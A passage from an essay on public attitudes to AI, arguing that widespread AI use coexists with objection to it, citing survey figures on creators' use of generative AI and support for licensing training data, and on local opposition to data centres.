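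People can use AI and still object to it, so its growing use doesn't refute any of this. The youngest adults in the King's College survey were more likely than older groups both to use AI regularly and to limit their use. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) makes a similar point about creative work. In a survey by Adobe, which sells AI tools, 86% of creators said they used generative AI. In the UK government's online consultation, 88% of respondents wanted AI companies to license the work they train on in every case. The two figures come from different groups, so they don't show how many people both use generative AI and want licensing.

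The "loud minority" argument may therefore apply to people who post #AISlop but not to opponents of data centres. A town where few people have ever posted the hashtag can still vote by a wide margin to keep a data centre out, and many of those voters will have recently used a chatbot.
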